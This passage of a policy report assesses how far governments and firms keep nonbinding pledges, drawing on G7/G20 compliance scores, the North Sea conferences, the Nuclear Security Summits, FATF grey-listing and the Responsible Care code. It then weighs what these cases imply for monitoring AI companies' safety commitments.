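A deadline makes failure easier to see, and the scoring rules reflect this. In Pittsburgh in 2009, G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies in the "medium term", which the scoring manual defines as five or six years. Until 2014, a government can cut its subsidies by less than a sixth each year and still count as complying. After that, a member that has finished or nearly finished gets +1, a member that is close and taking substantial measures gets 0, and the rest get −1. A government that cut its subsidies by a tenth of the original amount each year could therefore score well in 2012 and get −1 in 2015 for the same conduct.

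Numerical targets have a similar effect. For a promise to double aid over six years, the Program tells analysts to look for growth of about 12.5% a year. A government that raised aid by 8% in a year would normally score below +1, the full mark. If leaders had promised only to increase aid, the same 8% would probably earn +1. The Program also tells analysts to give the specific parts of a promise more weight than the vague parts.

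Precise promises may also require more of governments, which is how Kirton and Rapson explain the result on dates. Promises of money fit this explanation. Governments usually need a legislature to approve new spending, and anyone can compare the sum they promised with the sum they paid. At the G7, climate finance promises average 68%, compared with 73% for climate promises as a whole.

If precise promises require more change, a lower score can go with a larger change in conduct. The hypothetical Country B, for example, missed its target but changed more than Country A. The scores cannot show how much of the gap arises because failures are easier to see and how much because the promises are harder to keep. Under either explanation, the low score does not mean that setting a date made governments do less. Someone drafting an AI declaration could get a better score on this method by leaving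 out dates and money, but governments could then satisfy the declaration more easily without doing anything new.

### Adjusting for ambition

Kirton added an adjustment to the manual in March 2026 to try to deal with this problem. The aim is sensible, since a summit should not get full credit for promising to carry on as before. He asks whether a promise commits members to do more than they already do, and judges this mainly by the verb. "Adopt", "implement", "build", "enhance" and "dismantle" count as high ambition. "Reaffirm", "continue", "sustain", "support" and "develop a roadmap" count as low.

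He applied this to the interim scores for the 20 Kananaskis promises, which cover the first six months after the summit. He coded 12 promises as high ambition and eight as low. He then halved the scores of the low-ambition promises and combined the two groups according to their size:

0.60 × 78% + 0.40 × 35% = 61%

The unadjusted average was 75%. Kirton notes, "perhaps paradoxically", that governments complied more with ambitious promises (78%) than with unambitious ones (35%), even though ambitious promises should be harder to keep.

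Halving lowered the average for eight of the 20 promises from about 70% to 35%. The 70% figure follows from the 78% average for the other 12 and the 75% average for all 20. Most of the 43-point gap between the two groups therefore comes from the halving.

The manual does not list which eight promises Kirton coded as low, but van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report*, give the wording and score of all 20. The following eight fit his verb list and reproduce his averages for particular subjects:

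| Promise | Interim score |
|---|---|
| Reiterate commitment to peace in the Middle East | 94% |
| Continue to work with partners on infrastructure | 94% |
| Continue to support critical minerals projects | 81% |
| Explore all options to pressure Russia | 75% |
| Sustain investment in AI programs for smaller firms | 75% |
| Support people whom foreign governments target abroad | 69% |
| Support countries facing debt problems | 56% |
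| Develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets | 25% |

The eight low-ambition promises average 71% and the other 12 average 78%, so the real gap is about 7 points. One promise, the minerals roadmap, accounts for all of it. Without the roadmap, the low-ambition promises average 78%, the same as the ambitious ones. The roadmap's place in the low group is also debatable, because leaders promised a new document with minimum criteria for the market. If it counted as ambitious, the ambitious promises would average 74% and the low-ambition ones 78%, which would reverse Kirton's result.

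He also cites the 1996 summit in Lyon, where 12 ambitious promises averaged 78% and nine unambitious ones averaged 60%. He cannot have halved the 60%, because the original would then be 120%, so the Lyon and Kananaskis figures are not comparable. Still, the 18-point gap at Lyon is evidence that promises with active verbs score higher, at least for those 21 promises. Kirton also gives no reason for halving the scores at Kananaskis. Taking off a quarter would give Kananaskis 68% instead of 61%.

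The verbs are a weak measure of ambition. Leaders' statement that they were "determined to enhance border management" counts as ambitious and scored 94%, but any government that tightened its border a little could satisfy it. The coding has also changed. A list that Kirton added to the manual in 2020 puts "will support" among the strongly binding phrases, but a promise that "we will support" countries facing debt problems appears to count as low ambition in 2026. Results on binding verbs from different years may therefore not measure the same thing.

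The manual also proposes other signs of ambition, and describes promises with both a target and a timetable as the most ambitious. Using dates to measure ambition would reverse the G20 result, because dated G20 promises score lower. So whether governments keep ambitious promises less often depends on how a researcher defines ambition.

### Reading the correlations

Leaders chose the wording of every promise in these studies. They may use strong verbs where they already agree and add dates where they expect some members to delay. These habits would produce the G20 results even if verbs and dates had no effect. Controlling for GDP and the year does not solve this problem, because neither measures how hard each promise was or how much governments already wanted to do what it promised.

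Kirton and Cormier's figures suggest this missing information is important. One member's compliance, together with GDP, explains between 9% and 15% of the variance in the other members' compliance, while their models based on hosting, ministerial meetings and accountability explain less than 1%. They see this as evidence of reciprocity, with members keeping promises because the others do. A simpler explanation is that some promises are easy for everyone. Both could be true, but if promises differ that much in difficulty, a correlation between wording and scores can easily reflect difficulty instead.

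A researcher comparing two summits should check how many promises from each include dates or sums of money, since such promises tend to score lower at the G20. The correlations also give reason to doubt confident advice that deadlines raise compliance, but they do not show how adding a date would affect a particular promise.

A better test would compare promises that leaders repeat from one summit to the next. The manual already has categories for these, and some presumably gain or lose a deadline along the way. Comparing the versions with and without a deadline would hold the subject and much of the difficulty constant. Researchers would also need to measure what governments did in units such as dollars spent or subsidies cut, because a government must do more to earn the same score on the three-point scale when a promise has a deadline.

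## Dated pledges by governments: the North Sea conferences and the Nuclear Security Summits

The G7 and G20 scores show whether a government did enough to earn a mark, but not how much it did. Promises from two other series of meetings can be checked in more detail. From 1984 to 2006, ministers from the countries around the North Sea promised to cut pollution, often by a set percentage. From 2010 to 2016, leaders at the Nuclear Security Summits promised to protect or give up particular stocks of nuclear material. None of these promises was legally binding, but with the right data they could be checked against tonnes of nitrogen or shipments of uranium.

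### Promises to halve pollution

By the early 1980s, several treaties covered the North Sea, including the Oslo Convention on dumping and the Paris Convention on pollution from land. Some governments thought the bodies running them moved too slowly, according to the North Sea Conference's official history. West Germany therefore invited ministers to Bremen in 1984, hoping to speed up those bodies without writing new treaties. The ministers planned only one conference but eventually held six.

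Bremen produced broad guidelines. In London in November 1987, eight governments and the European Commission went much further. The text they adopted, the North Sea Conference's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987), includes these promises:

- **Toxic substances**: cut the total reaching the sea through rivers by about 50% between 1985 and 1995.
- **Nitrogen and phosphorus**: aim for a cut of about 50% over the same years, in areas where they are likely to cause pollution.
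- **Industrial waste**: stop dumping it by the end of 1989, except for material that governments can show to be harmless.
- **Burning waste at sea**: cut it by at least 65% by the start of 1991 and end it by the end of 1994.

Nitrogen and phosphorus, which come mostly from farms and sewage, feed algae that use up the water's oxygen when they decay. Ministers also promised national action plans, monitoring, and another conference in early 1990 to check progress.

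Every North Sea state prepared a detailed progress report for that conference in The Hague, a minister told the British Parliament (Hansard, *North Sea*). The ministers there tightened the terms. The London target applied to toxic substances as a total, so a government could have met it by cutting one or two major pollutants. The Hague declaration listed 36 substances and called for a 50% cut in each, and a 70% cut for dioxins, mercury, cadmium and lead. It also brought the deadline for ending burning at sea forward to 1991.

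### Which targets governments met

The North Sea Conference's *Progress Report* (2002) reports the cuts in nitrogen and phosphorus from 1985 to 2000. By then, ministers had replaced the 1995 deadline with "as soon as possible".

| Country | Cut in nitrogen | Cut in phosphorus |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 19% | 58% |
| Denmark | 43% | 73% |
| Germany | 38% | 66% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 63% |
| Norway | 32% | 57% |
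| Sweden | 44% | 33% |
| Switzerland | 16% | 61% |
| All seven, adding up their tonnes | 37% | 64% |

Six of the seven countries met the phosphorus target, no more than five years late, and none met the nitrogen target. France sent too little information for anyone to judge.

The difference comes mainly from the sources of the two nutrients. Much of the phosphorus came out of pipes, so governments could reduce it by building better sewage works, and manufacturers could take phosphates out of detergents. Most of the nitrogen ran off farmland. Germany cut the nitrogen from its factories by 79%, but the nitrogen from scattered sources, mainly farms, by only 16%. In Belgium, nitrogen from scattered sources rose by 15%. Some of the delay is physical, because nitrogen can spend up to 30 years in groundwater before it reaches the river Elbe.

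Environment ministers had also made a promise that depended on agriculture ministers, who first joined the talks in 1993, at a meeting where participants conceded that the nitrogen target would be missed. In Norway, for example, officials had agreed on a 50% fertilizer tax, but the final talks between the environment and agriculture authorities cut it to a third of that rate.

The results for toxic substances were better. Governments reported halving their releases of many of the listed substances. The main exceptions were copper, nickel, zinc and several pesticides. Most governments with data reached a 70% cut for mercury, cadmium and lead.

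Burning waste at sea ended in 1991, three years before the London deadline. Britain kept dumping some industrial waste until 1992, about three years late. These bans are easier to judge than the percentage targets. Victor (1997), in *Compliance with Environmental Treaties*, notes that compliance and effectiveness coincide only when a promise names exactly the change in behavior that the problem requires, as a ban on dumping does.

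### What the percentages leave out

The London text did not specify whether the nutrient target applied to nutrients leaving farms and pipes or to those reaching the sea. Governments picked their own methods and sources, and the Paris Commission's successor adopted common guidelines only in 2000, five years after the original deadline. Many governments also lacked reliable figures for 1985, the agreed baseline year.

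The choice of method could decide whether a country appeared to meet its pledge. Germany reported a 41% cut in nickel, but the figure would have been 52% without groundwater, which contains a lot of natural nickel that policy can't reduce. Countries that reported only on factories had an easier time than those that also counted farms and traffic, so the country with the most thorough reporting could appear to have made the least progress.

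Governments could also decide where the nutrient target applied. Britain declared that its North Sea coast had no problem areas, so it did not have to cut its nutrient pollution. Victor thinks Britain supported the conferences because this made its costly commitments cheap. Norway's parliament, he says, instead declared the country's entire coast sensitive. But the area that Norway reported on in 2002 left out the west coast, where most of its fish farms were. Along the southern part of the west coast, fish farming accounted for 76% of the phosphorus released.

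### Binding rules for the same sea

Treaties and European law covered many of the same problems as the North Sea pledges, so one can compare binding and nonbinding commitments. In 1991 the European Community adopted binding directives on nitrates from farms and on urban wastewater. Ten years later, according to the 2002 progress report, most member states were still far behind on both. The European Commission had started about 50 legal actions over nitrates since 1994. Half of those cases had closed, six had ended in judgments against governments, and almost every member state was breaking the nitrates directive in some way.

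Farm pollution was therefore still hard to control under binding law. But the law let the Commission keep pressing for compliance, and according to the progress report, the lawsuits sped up implementation. Under the conferences, ministers who missed a target could drop the deadline.

Writing rules into a treaty was not enough by itself either. In 1995 the North Sea ministers promised to quickly ratify new treaty rules on air pollution from ships. Governments adopted those rules in 1997, but by 2002 only Norway and Sweden had ratified them, so they were not yet in force.

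Nitrogen oxides, which come from engines and power plants, offer a clearer comparison of binding and nonbinding promises. The Sofia Protocol of 1988, a binding treaty, required countries to hold emissions at their 1987 level by 1994. Norway and some others also made a nonbinding promise to cut them by 30% by 1998. Norway missed that target. Victor says it had signed under pressure from its Nordic neighbors, which suffered badly from acid rain.

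*The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares the Sofia Protocol with a European Union directive that covered some of the same countries. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions among countries under a rule with the change among countries outside it. The protocol at first appears to have reduced emissions, but the effect turns out to come from the directive, probably because the EU can enforce its rules. The paper calls the protocol "soft", but it was a treaty, so the finding is better evidence that enforcement matters than that legally binding form does.

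Binding and nonbinding rules also worked together. Skjærseth (2006), in *Protecting the North-East Atlantic*, argues that the North Sea conferences sped up decisions in the EU and under the OSPAR Convention, which replaced the Oslo and Paris conventions. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, found that ambitious goals on the North Sea, air pollution and fishing subsidies were easier to agree on in nonbinding form. They think this is mainly because nonbinding texts are more flexible, and less because governments can avoid ratification at home.

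### Did the declarations cause the cuts?

Some of the cuts would have happened anyway. The baseline year was 1985, two years before ministers signed the London declaration, so cuts made in between counted toward the pledge. A 1990 North Sea Conference report acknowledges that governments had started some of their policies before London.

Germany, which accounted for 63% of the nitrogen that the seven countries released in 1985, is a further complication. Its figures cover an area larger than West Germany, so they must include part of the former East, where many factories closed after reunification in 1990. Those closures probably explain some of the 79% cut in industrial nitrogen.

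Britain is the closest thing to a comparison group because it had exempted itself from the nutrient target. Its phosphorus fell by about 40% and its nitrogen barely changed, while phosphorus fell by 64% and nitrogen by 37% in the seven countries with a target. But Britain measured what its rivers carried into the sea, whereas the other figures are estimates of what farms, factories and sewage works released. In Norway and Sweden, estimated releases fell but the rivers carried more nitrogen and phosphorus than before, so by Britain's measure both would look worse than Britain.

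There are better reasons to think the declarations had some effect. The nitrogen target clearly went beyond existing plans, since no government came close to 50% even with five extra years. Norway was outside the EU, and EU policy played little part in its 1992 plan for cutting nutrients, so the London promise is the most likely international cause. According to the progress report, the percentage targets were an important stimulus for cutting toxic substances. Officials wrote that report about their own governments, but they also reported the failures. The declarations probably brought forward work on sewage and industry that governments could afford, and did much less about farming.

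Later declarations were vaguer. Hagebro (2006), in *Are the International North Sea Conferences Making Progress?*, sorted the verbs in five declarations into four groups, from neutral ones such as "note" to ones that commit ministers to something checkable, such as "reduce" or "prohibit". The share of checkable verbs fell from 19% at The Hague in 1990 to 2% in 1995 and 4% in 2002, while the total number of verbs and phrases counted across all four groups rose from 57 to 226.

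He calls the method "pseudo-scientific", and it does miss things. For example, the 1995 conference set a goal of ending all releases of hazardous substances within 25 years, a date so distant that nobody then in office would have to account for it. The British government told Parliament that it did not consider the goal "currently practicable" (Hansard, 1995). Hagebro suggests that ministers became cautious because earlier promises were proving expensive and unpopular, and because the public had lost interest. The conferences ended in 2006 and left the follow-up to the OSPAR Commission.

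### House gifts and gift baskets

Each government could write its own promise at the Nuclear Security Summits, which were held out of fear that terrorists would steal material for a bomb. *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021) recounts that in April 2009 US President Barack Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

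Each summit issued a communiqué that all participants had to accept. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) consider these texts mostly symbolic and credit most of the progress to national pledges. Obama had asked leaders to bring such pledges to the first summit as "house gifts". Canada, Chile and Ukraine promised to give up their highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. Mexico promised to convert a research reactor to run on uranium that can't be used in a bomb.

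At the 2012 summit, groups of countries also presented 13 joint statements, called "gift baskets". Each covered one subject, such as national legislation or technical cooperation, and governments could choose whether to sign. The Arms Control Association (2014), a research and advocacy group in Washington, found that 42 of the 53 participating countries had signed at least one. Willing countries could therefore make stronger promises than all 53 would have agreed to.

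These pledges suited the countries that made them better than a common percentage target would have. A country with a single research reactor could promise to convert it, and anyone could later check whether it had, without a baseline year or an agreed way of measuring. But no rule required the pledges to add up to the goal.

### How outside groups counted

The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, both nonprofits, listed the pledges by country and subject and reported the share that governments had completed. Governments had completed about 60% after one year, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), which helped pay for the work. *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* (Davenport, 2012) reported about 80% by March 2012, just before the Seoul summit. That count covered 67 pledges by 30 leaders, so governments had completed about 54.

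The 60% figure after a year is close to the 62% of G7 promises that members meet in full, though the methods differ. The figure was higher a year later, so a one-year score can count promises as broken when they are only slow to be kept.

As in the G7 scores, every pledge counts equally, regardless of size. The percentage also depends on what counts as a pledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted just over 50 from the 2010 summit, made by 29 countries. Most importantly, governments chose the pledges that were counted, so a selection effect should be strongest here. Davenport warned that much of the work would remain even if governments completed every pledge.

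The common goal was harder to meet than the individual promises, and governments had not met it by April 2013, four years after Obama's speech. A progress report that July, summarized in the U.S.-Korea Institute's *2014 Nuclear Security Summit Must Focus On Building an International Nuclear Security* (2013), found that the summits had spurred action but that individual countries' efforts were inadequate. Governments could keep most of their promises and still miss the goal because they had not promised enough to reach it.

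### New action or existing plans?

Some of the national pledges known as "house gifts" were plans that predated the summits. Russia shut down its plutonium production reactor in the week of the 2010 summit, but it had agreed with the United States in the 1990s to close its remaining reactors of this kind. The summit may have influenced when Russia announced the closure, but it cannot have been the reason for it.

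Ukraine offers stronger evidence that the summits had an effect. In 2010 it promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left in March 2012, the month leaders met in Seoul. The United States helped with the removal, so the pledge was part of a deal. Even so, the summit set a deadline for both sides, and Ukraine's president would have had to face the other leaders if the material had still been there.

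Governments also had plenty of easy improvements left to make. Before 2010, rules for nuclear security lagged well behind those for nuclear safety or arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Sprint to Marathon*, and governments did not always follow the security rules that existed. A request from the US president could be enough to make a government prioritize an improvement. The Arms Control Association (2016) reported that by 2016 every participating country had made at least one national pledge, and that Canada, Japan and Kazakhstan were among those that had made the most.

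Nobody has traced all these pledges back through national plans, so the share that the summits caused is unknown. The summits most likely sped up projects that specialists already wanted but that had lacked a leader's attention. That is useful when the danger is theft, because material removed from a country two years early can't be stolen there during those two years.

### After the last summit

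The Nuclear Security Summits depended on leaders continuing to attend. In late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the West, Russia said it would not help prepare the 2016 summit, and it did not attend. The summit went ahead without the country that had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable nuclear material.

Those who attended adopted action plans to continue the work through five international organizations, including the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Global Risk Insights' *The result of the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* describes the plans as often vague and notes that major countries had not joined the most concrete agreements. Senior officials from many of the participating governments kept meeting in a contact group, but leaders no longer had a summit at which to announce pledges.

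The Arms Control Association warned before the 2016 summit that regular pledging might end with it. Two years later, in *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, the association's researchers were still urging states to make new national commitments, citing a drone that crashed into a French nuclear facility that July.

One result of the summits has lasted without further meetings. In 2005 governments agreed to amend the main binding treaty on protecting nuclear material to cover material used and stored within a country as well as international shipments. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the treaty's parties, and leaders at the 2012 Seoul summit set a goal of bringing it into force by 2014. It took effect in May 2016, two years late and a few weeks after the last summit. Russia, which ratified it in 2008, is still bound by it.

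## Monitoring with and without consequences: money laundering and the chemical industry

The North Sea ministers reported on their own progress, and when they missed a deadline they could drop it. Other nonbinding schemes are stricter, though "monitoring" can mean different things. Reporting means that the party that made the promise describes its own conduct. Outside checking means that someone else checks whether that description is true. A sanction is a penalty for falling short, which may come from the scheme's organizers or from third parties such as customers. None of these requires a treaty. The international campaign against money laundering combines all three, while the chemical industry's voluntary code began with reporting alone.

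### How countries end up on the grey list

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) describes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as an intergovernmental body that issues nonbinding recommendations on money laundering (passing off the proceeds of crime as legitimate money) and terrorist financing. The United States, the rest of the G7 and a few other European countries founded it in 1989. The United States had made money laundering a crime and worried that its banks would lose business to banks in countries that had not.

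FATF has only 39 member countries and no standing charter, Morse explained in a talk about her later book on the subject. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow the FATF standards, although they are not FATF members. The process runs as follows:

1. **Review.** Officials from other governments rate how well a country's laws match each recommendation, from compliant to noncompliant. They also rate how well the laws work in practice.
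2. **Eligibility.** A country with enough failing ratings automatically qualifies for listing, but gets some time to show that it is fixing the problems.
3. **Grey list.** If it does too little, FATF names it publicly. Its government commits to an action plan with agreed deadlines and reports on its progress.
4. **Escalation.** Countries that stall can move to a warning list, and then to a blacklist that tells banks to apply extra checks. FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.
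5. **Removal.** FATF takes a country off the list once it has completed its plan.

The grey list has a milder official name, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and describes the countries on it as "actively working with the FATF". In June 2026 it included 22 jurisdictions, among them Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. FATF has since removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to the Finnish financial supervisor's page *International cooperation*. FATF also told Vietnam that it would consider next steps if Vietnam made no tangible improvements by FATF's next meeting.

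### Whether listing changed laws

Morse's study tests whether listing led countries to make financing terrorism a crime. About 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did six years later. To find out how much of this change came from the list, she used a survival model to compare how soon listed and unlisted countries that still lacked a strong law passed one.

In the version of the model that covers the most countries (137, of which 74 passed such a law), a listed country was about nine times as likely as an unlisted one to pass the law at any given time. The margin of error is roughly five to 17 times, and other versions in Morse's appendix give estimates between about six and ten. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 25% of the unlisted ones.

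The model also separates the effect of being eligible for listing from the effect of being listed. Apart from the effect of listing, eligible countries passed the law at about the same estimated rate as other countries. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a bad review did little until FATF published the country's name.

Publishing the FATF list matters because banks act on it. National regulators require banks to screen their customers and check risky ones more closely, and fines for failures in this area came to almost $2 billion in 2021. But nobody agrees on how to tell which countries are risky, so banks can use the list as a simple answer and feed it into their risk models. Customers in listed countries then face delays and higher fees, and some banks stop serving those countries.

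Morse estimates that cross-border bank lending to a country was about a quarter lower when it was on the list. She used quarterly data on 57 countries from 2010 to 2015 and compared each country with itself over time. She also ran the test on data from 2006 to 2008, as if the listings had happened a few years earlier, and found no such drop, so lending to the countries that FATF later listed was probably not already falling.

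When FATF lists a country, banks there lobby for stricter rules, which they rarely do otherwise. In the Philippines, lending changed little at first, but it fell sharply when FATF threatened to move the country to a harsher list. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad then pushed for a new law. Across all countries, listing had a larger effect where cross-border banking mattered more.

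Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) reran earlier models in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* and concluded that the results cast doubt on the idea that markets explain the lists' effects. Their paper is a draft, and they dispute why the lists work more than whether they do. FATF can also put pressure on governments in other ways. Turkey, for example, changed its law after FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

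The countries FATF listed were not a random sample. None of them had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the countries it never listed, so they had more obvious gaps to fill. But the listed countries overtook the others, whereas without the list one would expect the weakest countries to be slow. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer than many listed countries to pass comprehensive laws.

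### Laws that countries do not enforce

States have found it easier to outlaw money laundering than to enforce those laws. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) notes that 96% of states comply fully or largely with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, another leak, revealed that banks and law firms around the world routinely broke the rules. Nershi also cites field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers properly, with those in wealthy countries among the worst.

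In response, FATF began a new round of reviews that gives more weight to results, and in October 2025 it adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia (FATF 2025). But results are hard to measure. Morse says that countries have fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after they adopt comprehensive laws, though she can't say that the laws are the cause. There is no good measure of money laundering. The list clearly changed what legislatures did, but its effect on crime is unknown.

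Some countries also return to the list. Of the 57 countries listed at some point between February 2010 and June 2016, 46 had left by the end of that period, typically after about three years. Eight of those 46 were on the list again in June 2026: Angola, Bolivia, Kenya, Kuwait, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam. FATF now asks for more than it did in 2010, so a second listing doesn't necessarily mean a government undid its reforms.

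Banks have also gone further than FATF intended. Some Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now have one, and for a while Vanuatu and Nauru had none. Other banking regulations contributed to these losses. FATF has urged banks to judge risks case by case, but it doesn't control the banks. Penalties that third parties impose can be powerful, but a scheme's organizers cannot easily adjust them.

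### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The chemical industry wrote its voluntary code to repair its reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group whose members made most of the industry's output, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

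The program had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes prescribed procedures but let each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount, so a company could have satisfied it by using less office paper.

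Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to verify it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

King and Lenox could test the program because US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They tracked 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, and judged the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

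Companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they also polluted more for their size and sector. The program seems to have attracted companies with a lot to gain from looking responsible, which is a different selection effect from the one Downs and his co-authors described.

Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was too uncertain to show harm, but they still found no sign of a benefit. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the whole period, so members could truthfully have reported large cuts. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about two among members.

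This result may not capture everything the program achieved. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered things that emissions data miss, such as emergency planning. King and Lenox themselves raise the possibility that the program put pressure on non-members, for example by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the program's effect, but the code would have worked mainly on companies that never signed it.

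Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the fact that companies choose whether to join. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants owned by non-members, again weighting by toxicity. The two studies cover many of the same plants and years, so they are not independent, but the second makes it harder to attribute the first result to which companies joined.

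King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code may make things worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Outsiders can spot the laggards when each company responds to public pressure in its own way, but under a code the companies all look alike, and a company that feels less pressure may make less effort. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, since every company benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it helped to earn it.

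Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found other voluntary pollution programs quite effective, though they note that researchers disagree sharply about this.

### Adding outside checks

In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring members to obtain certification from an independent third party. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King gives his research with Lenox some of the credit for the reform. He thinks effective programs need impartial checks as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

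Non-members did not have to meet the new requirement, so researchers can compare how members and non-members changed after 2005, as Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) recognized in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, makes this comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found that, on average, certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

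This is weaker evidence against outside checking than it sounds. Serious accidents are rare, so the effect of even a useful reform could be hard to detect. A certifier can also only check whether a company meets the code's requirements. If the code requires a procedure for reducing waste, a company that has one passes, however much it pollutes.

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging comparison. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical program, and regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the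 commission ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox hypothesize from this contrast that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". These outsiders should be independent of the industry and have enough access to know what individual companies are doing. The commission had this access and could also close a plant, but most certifiers have only the access.

### Whether a treaty would do better

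Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give reasons to doubt that a government frustrated with voluntary schemes needs a treaty. They summarize a 2022 review, led by Hoffman, of every quantitative study the review team could find of what treaties had achieved. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Of these, 82 had enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

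Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these treaties, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defines an enforcement mechanism as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

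Studies found the largest treaty effects when they measured from signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. If legal force caused these effects, one would expect the opposite order. Hoffman and Poirier think that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than its legal status does.

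The review compares treaties with one another and not with nonbinding agreements, so it can't show that the two work equally well. It also converts every result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, so a large study of a small effect can outrank a small study of a large one. Finally, governments may accept sanctions mainly on subjects where they already intend to cooperate, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is.

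A list like FATF's could also have much less effect on another subject. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, and countries may follow international rules on finance readily because foreign banks and investors reward them for it.

### How much of this applies to AI companies

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, which in some ways makes monitoring easier, because small groups have less trouble with free riders. The nuclear institute also had few members. But FATF's list is most effective against countries that need access to foreign banks, and those banks mostly answer to regulators in rich countries. The leading AI companies are in a stronger position, because many of their customers depend on them and their home governments want them to succeed.

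AI also has no obvious equivalent of the banks. A bank consults the FATF list because its own regulator may fine it for taking on risky customers. Large customers, insurers or investors could similarly refuse to deal with AI companies that break their safety pledges, but so far few have a comparable legal reason to. Outside groups already score the companies on their promises, but Morse's results for countries that were eligible but unlisted suggest that the scores will have little effect if nobody acts on them.

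Speed is a bigger problem. Countries typically took about three years to get off the FATF list, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. An annual review would often describe a model the company no longer sells. Safety tests also have to be repeated for each new model, whereas a law against money laundering stays in force until repealed. An AI scheme based on FATF would need to time its reviews to new models and set action plans that take weeks.

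The findings on Responsible Care probably carry over best to AI, because they concern competing companies that make promises partly to protect their reputation. AI pledges also tend to cover procedures, such as publishing a safety framework, and the G7's Hiroshima reporting scheme relies on companies' descriptions of their own practices. The chemical evidence suggests that companies can make such promises and not improve, or even behave worse than companies that promised nothing.

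It would be harder to find out whether this is happening in AI. King and Lenox stress that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a similar study would be almost impossible in many others. There is no public inventory of the risks that each AI model poses. When Apple joined the White House commitments in July 2024, it brought the number of companies to 16, too few for the statistical methods that worked on thousands of plants. An inspector would have to look directly at each company's models and internal records.

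The treaty review covers only agreements between states, so it is more relevant to the summit declarations than to company pledges. Poirier and Hoffman found suggestive evidence that treaties had weaker effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because a text has to be vaguer to satisfy everyone. A deal among the few governments that host frontier AI companies might therefore achieve more than a declaration signed by dozens, particularly if breaking it carried a penalty.

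## What G7 and G20 leaders promised on AI

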